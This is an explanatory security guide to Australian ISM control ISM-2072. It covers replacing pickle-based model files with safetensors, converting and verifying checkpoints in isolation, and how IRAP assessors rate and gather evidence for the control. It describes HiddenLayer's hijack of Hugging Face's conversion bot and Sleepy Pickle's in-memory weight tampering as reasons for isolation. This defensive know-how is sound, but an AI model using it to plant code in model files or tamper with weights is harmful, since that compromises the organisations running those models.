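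- A language model summarises applications. Its seven billion weights are in safetensors files, with the publisher's Python code in the same folder.
- An image model sorts scanned documents. Its 25 million weights are in an old PyTorch checkpoint from a contractor.
- A scikit-learn classifier sends emails to the right team. A former employee trained it and saved it with joblib.

### Finding every model file

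The agency may have models that its managers don't know about, so engineers should search servers, laptops, backups and the folders where software libraries store downloaded files. They should also search the agency's source code for commands that load models, because a program may download a model at start-up and delete it afterwards.

Containers, which package a program with everything it needs, are easy to overlook. A container image consists of layers, and a file deleted in one layer is still present in the layer beneath. Engineers therefore need to search each layer, not just the files visible when the container runs.

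For products it buys, the agency has to ask suppliers which models the products include and in what format. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* advises organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Under ISM-1730, developers should give customers a software bill of materials. This may list only software and not the model, but an entry for joblib would be a reason to ask more questions.

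File sizes can also reveal a problem. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 GB, but the agency's language model folder holds 28 GB because somebody downloaded the whole repository, including an older pickle copy of the same weights. The engineers delete the copy after confirming that no program uses it.

For each remaining file, the inventory should record the location, hash, format, source and owner, and which program loads it.

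### Identifying a format from its content

A file's extension is only a clue. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* lists four extensions for PyTorch files, including .bin, which many unrelated programs also use. Anyone can rename a file too. The first few bytes are more informative:

| The file begins with | Likely format | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| An eight-byte length, then { | Safetensors | Whether the whole file passes the library's checks |
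| GGUF | GGUF | The chat template |
| PK | Zip archive | The contents: data.pkl points to PyTorch, and .npy files to NumPy |
| Hexadecimal 80, then a small version number | Pickle, joblib, dill or an early PyTorch checkpoint | Nothing more, because the file fails |
| Hexadecimal 1F 8B or 78 | Compressed data, possibly joblib | What is inside |
| Hexadecimal 93, then NUMPY | NumPy array | Whether it is an object array |
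| Hexadecimal 89, then HDF | HDF5 | Whether it holds a full Keras model |

The agency's image model is a zip archive with a data.pkl file, and its classifier begins with hexadecimal 80. Both fail.

Some files, including ONNX files and those in the two oldest versions of pickle, have no identifying mark. The agency should treat such a file as unsafe until somebody identifies its format.

A matching mark isn't conclusive either. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), from the safetensors audit, points out that the length at the start of a safetensors file can double as another format's identifying mark. A checker should therefore validate the whole file with a current version of the safetensors library. The agency's programs should also open it only with that library, so that no other loader can interpret it differently.

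### Looking for the publisher's own safe version

If the publisher offers a safetensors version, the agency does not have to open the pickle file. Google advises publishers to convert existing models to a safe format before sharing them. The agency still needs to confirm that the safetensors file contains the same version of the model and that the publisher released or approved the file.

The contractor that supplied the image model has closed, so the agency has to convert that model itself.

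The language model's weights are already in a safe format, but its Python code has to be handled separately. Engineers first check whether a newer version of Transformers supports the model without that code. If not, they review the code and keep an approved copy, so the publisher can't change what the agency runs. This also fits ISM-2029, under which organisations should import software components only from trustworthy sources.

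### Converting the image model

Conversion means opening the unsafe file at least once, so the agency does it on a machine where hidden code could do little harm:

1. An engineer records the checkpoint's hash and copies it to a temporary virtual machine. The machine has no network connection, passwords, access tokens or shared folders.
2. The engineer opens the checkpoint with PyTorch's restricted loader. If the loader refuses, the engineer uses an inspection tool to see which functions the file names before deciding whether to continue.
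3. The engineer extracts the tensors, leaves out anything needed only for training, and saves them as safetensors.
4. The engineer runs the old model on 200 sample scans and saves its answers as plain text.
5. The engineer moves only the safetensors file and the answers to a clean machine, then destroys the virtual machine.

Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the company's public conversion service as the easiest method. The service works only on models already on the hub, so it doesn't suit an agency's internal model. Engineers can instead run the service's script on their own computers. In one version of the script, pressing Enter is enough to accept Hugging Face's warning about opening pickle files.

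In 2024, researchers found a way to impersonate the conversion bot, which shows why isolation matters. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, code hidden in the researchers' model ran on the machine that held the bot's access token. That machine needed network access to download models, so the code could have sent the token out. The bot had already made 42,657 contributions, so many owners would probably have trusted its proposals.

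The researchers did not take the token, and they contacted Hugging Face before publishing. In a replica of the service, they showed that hidden code could remain after one request and affect later ones. The agency should therefore use a fresh machine for each file, even if it has many to convert.

### Comparing the old and new files

The researchers' model also disabled the converter's file-size check during conversion. A check run on the machine that opened the pickle therefore can't be fully trusted, and the agency repeats the comparison on a clean machine.

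The engineer compares the name, shape, number type and values of every tensor in the two files. The image model's first layer, for example, has 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 numbers, which at four bytes each should take up 37,632 bytes in each file. There is little reason to check only a sample, because the whole model is about 100 MB, and even a 14 GB model takes only 28 seconds to read from disk at 500 MB a second.

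| Difference | Possible innocent cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A name is missing | Two names shared one tensor | Confirm the sharing, and check that loading restores it |
| The shape has changed | The converter rearranged the tensor | Convert again without rearranging |
| The number type has changed | The converter reduced the precision | Convert again at full precision |
| The values have changed | A conversion error | Stop and find out whether hidden code altered the weights |

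Shared tensors are common in language models, and Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* recommends a pair of functions for saving and loading models that contain them. The saving function drops the duplicates and adds a note to the file, but Hugging Face warns that these notes are not enough to recover the full sharing structure.

Comparing the values' raw bytes is stricter than comparing them as numbers. Numerical comparison treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bytes differ, and it treats "not a number" as different from itself even when the bytes are identical.

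If an attack like Sleepy Pickle altered the weights in memory, comparing the new file with that same memory would not reveal the change. A simple program can instead read the old values straight from the checkpoint's zip archive, where they are stored as blocks of numbers, without running data.pkl. The engineer hashes each block and looks for the same hash among the new file's tensors. Tensors that use only part of a block need a separate check.

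If every tensor matches bit for bit, the conversion has preserved the weights. A match doesn't show that the original weights were safe, because the conversion would copy any backdoor in them. It also doesn't show that the new program uses the weights correctly.

To test the last point, the engineer runs the converted model on the same 200 sample scans, with any random features turned off, and compares its answers with the old model's. Different hardware can cause tiny rounding differences, so the engineer should decide in advance how much variation to accept. A larger difference might mean that a setting is wrong or that a tensor failed to load and still has its random starting values.

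This test can accidentally compare a file with itself, as Hugging Face's script seems to have done. The script was supposed to run the old and new models on the same input, but it loaded both from the same folder with the same command, and the old file was in a subfolder. It had already compared the tensors separately. The agency can avoid this mistake by deliberately changing one weight and confirming that its comparison reports a difference.

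### The classifier that won't convert

The email classifier is a random forest with a custom text-cleaning step that the agency's engineers can't convert to ONNX. Skops probably wouldn't solve the problem, because HiddenLayer lists both joblib and skops among the formats vulnerable to code execution.

Because the agency still has the labelled emails, retraining is more attractive than replacing the classifier with a bought product or a general language model. A linear model with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and ten teams has 200,000 weights. At four bytes each, they take up 800 KB in a safetensors file, and the vocabulary fits in a plain text file. Retraining the random forest and saving it with joblib again wouldn't help, because the new file would be in the same format as the old one.

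Training the linear model might take minutes, but checking that it sends emails to the right teams could take months. Meanwhile, the agency asks to keep using the old model under an exception. It runs the old model in an isolated service that receives the text of an email and returns only a team name. The service has no passwords and can't start network connections. Before loading the model file, the service checks the file's hash against an approved value.

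The agency records the exception in its system security plan, and its chief information security officer approves it for six months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025) specifies that the documentation for an alternative measure should include a justification, monitoring procedures and any limits on using the system. The end date is particularly useful because old joblib files often need an old version of scikit-learn, which the agency would also have to keep running.

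### How an assessor rates the control

For systems up to SECRET, the agency can use its own assessors or hire one from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), according to the Australian Signals Directorate. Only the Directorate's assessors or their delegates can assess TOP SECRET systems.

IRAP assessors do not certify a system or declare it compliant. They rate each control and describe weaknesses, and the authorising officer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate defines the ratings, and the examples below are interpretations for ISM-2072:

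| Rating | Possible case at the agency |
|---|---|
| Effective | Every model is in a safe format, and the import check refuses pickle files |
| Ineffective | The import check refuses .pkl files but accepts the same file under another name |
| Alternate control | The joblib classifier runs in isolation, with monitoring and an end date |
| Not implemented | The security officer has accepted the risk, but nothing else reduces it |
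| No visibility | A supplier won't let the assessor examine the models in its product |
| Not applicable | The system stores no models |
| Not assessed | The assessor has not yet looked at the control |

Assessors could disagree about the classifier's rating. An alternate control has to meet the original control's intent, and isolation limits what hidden code can reach but doesn't stop it from running. A strict assessor could therefore rate the control as ineffective. But the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a server that can't receive security updates and will be shut down within two months. Until then, it runs on a separate, closely monitored part of the network, and the assessor accepts this as an alternate control. The classifier's case is similar, and the hash check strengthens it by preventing the service from loading a substituted file.

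If all three models belong to one system, the classifier can lower the rating for the whole system. Separate systems would receive separate ratings.

### What counts as evidence

The Australian Signals Directorate divides evidence into four grades. Applied to the agency's import check, they might look like this:

| Grade | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Submits a harmless pickle file and sees the check refuse it |
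| Good | Reads the check's settings on the live system |
| Fair | Receives a screenshot of the settings |
| Poor | Reads a policy or hears from an employee that the check exists |

To test refusal, the assessor can use a pickle file that only prints a word. The system should reject the file before loading it, so the word should never appear, and should log the attempt. The assessor then repeats the test with the file renamed. An ordinary safetensors file should still load, because a check that refuses everything is probably broken and staff will find a way round it. ISM-2057 calls for tests of both refusal and acceptance on a program's input rules.

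The test should cover the program that loads the model as well as the import check. An engineer with server access might copy a pickle file straight into the model folder, and the program should refuse to load it.

An inventory is good evidence only if somebody has compared it with the files on the disks. If the agency has 400 model files and four are pickles, an assessor who examines 20 at random has about an 81% chance of missing all four. A program can identify every file's format quickly, so the assessor should ask for a full search and watch it run. Sampling makes more sense for servers that all receive their models from one central system.

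The assessment report should show the authorising officer the extent of the search. The Australian Signals Directorate's template, *IRAP Security Assessment Report* (2025), has sections for the evidence, the testing and sampling methods, the system's suppliers, and anything the assessor left out and why.

### How an unsafe system can pass

An assessor could rate the control as effective even though a program still loads pickle files. This can happen in several ways:

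- **The program has a fallback.** It loads safetensors when it can, but switches to a pickle copy if the safetensors file is missing. The assessor can remove the safetensors file from a test system and see what happens.
- **The program converts at start-up.** It downloads a pickle, converts it and keeps only the safetensors file. The disk looks clean, but the program opens an unsafe file each time it starts.
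- **A scanner found nothing.** A clean scan doesn't change the file's format, so a pickle still fails.
- **The agency plans to convert its models.** Assessors can mention planned work, but they rate only what is already in place.
- **A supplier's report is too old.** Assessors must start with the latest edition of the manual, but a report from before September 2025 can't cover ISM-2072 because the control did not exist.
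- **The assessor lacks the right expertise.** Somebody who doesn't know that a .pt file contains a pickle may accept it as a file of numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate requires assessors to bring in specialists for technology they don't understand well.

A rating of "effective" for ISM-2072 also gives little assurance about the Python code that came with the language model. The assessor should look for the agency's review of that code under other controls and check that the copy on the server is the one the engineers approved.
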